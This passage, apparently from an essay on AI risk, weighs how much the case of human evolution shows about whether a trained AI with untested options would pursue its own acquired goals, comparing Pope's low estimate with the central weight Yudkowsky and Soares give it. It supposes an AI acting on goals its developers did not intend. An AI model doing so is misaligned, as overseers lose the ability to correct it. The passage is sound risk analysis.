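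The human case still offers some evidence about what a trained AI would do with options far beyond any that its developers could test, which experiments can't yet show. Humans are the only well-known example of a learner that acquired such options, and they used them to pursue what they already wanted. But they are a single example, and evolution couldn't supply the intended concept, correct individual actions or step in when things went wrong. The example is enough to take seriously the possibility that an AI would do the same, but far too little to say how likely that is. Even on this question, Pope's 4 per cent seems closer to the right weight for the human case than the central place that Yudkowsky and Soares give it.
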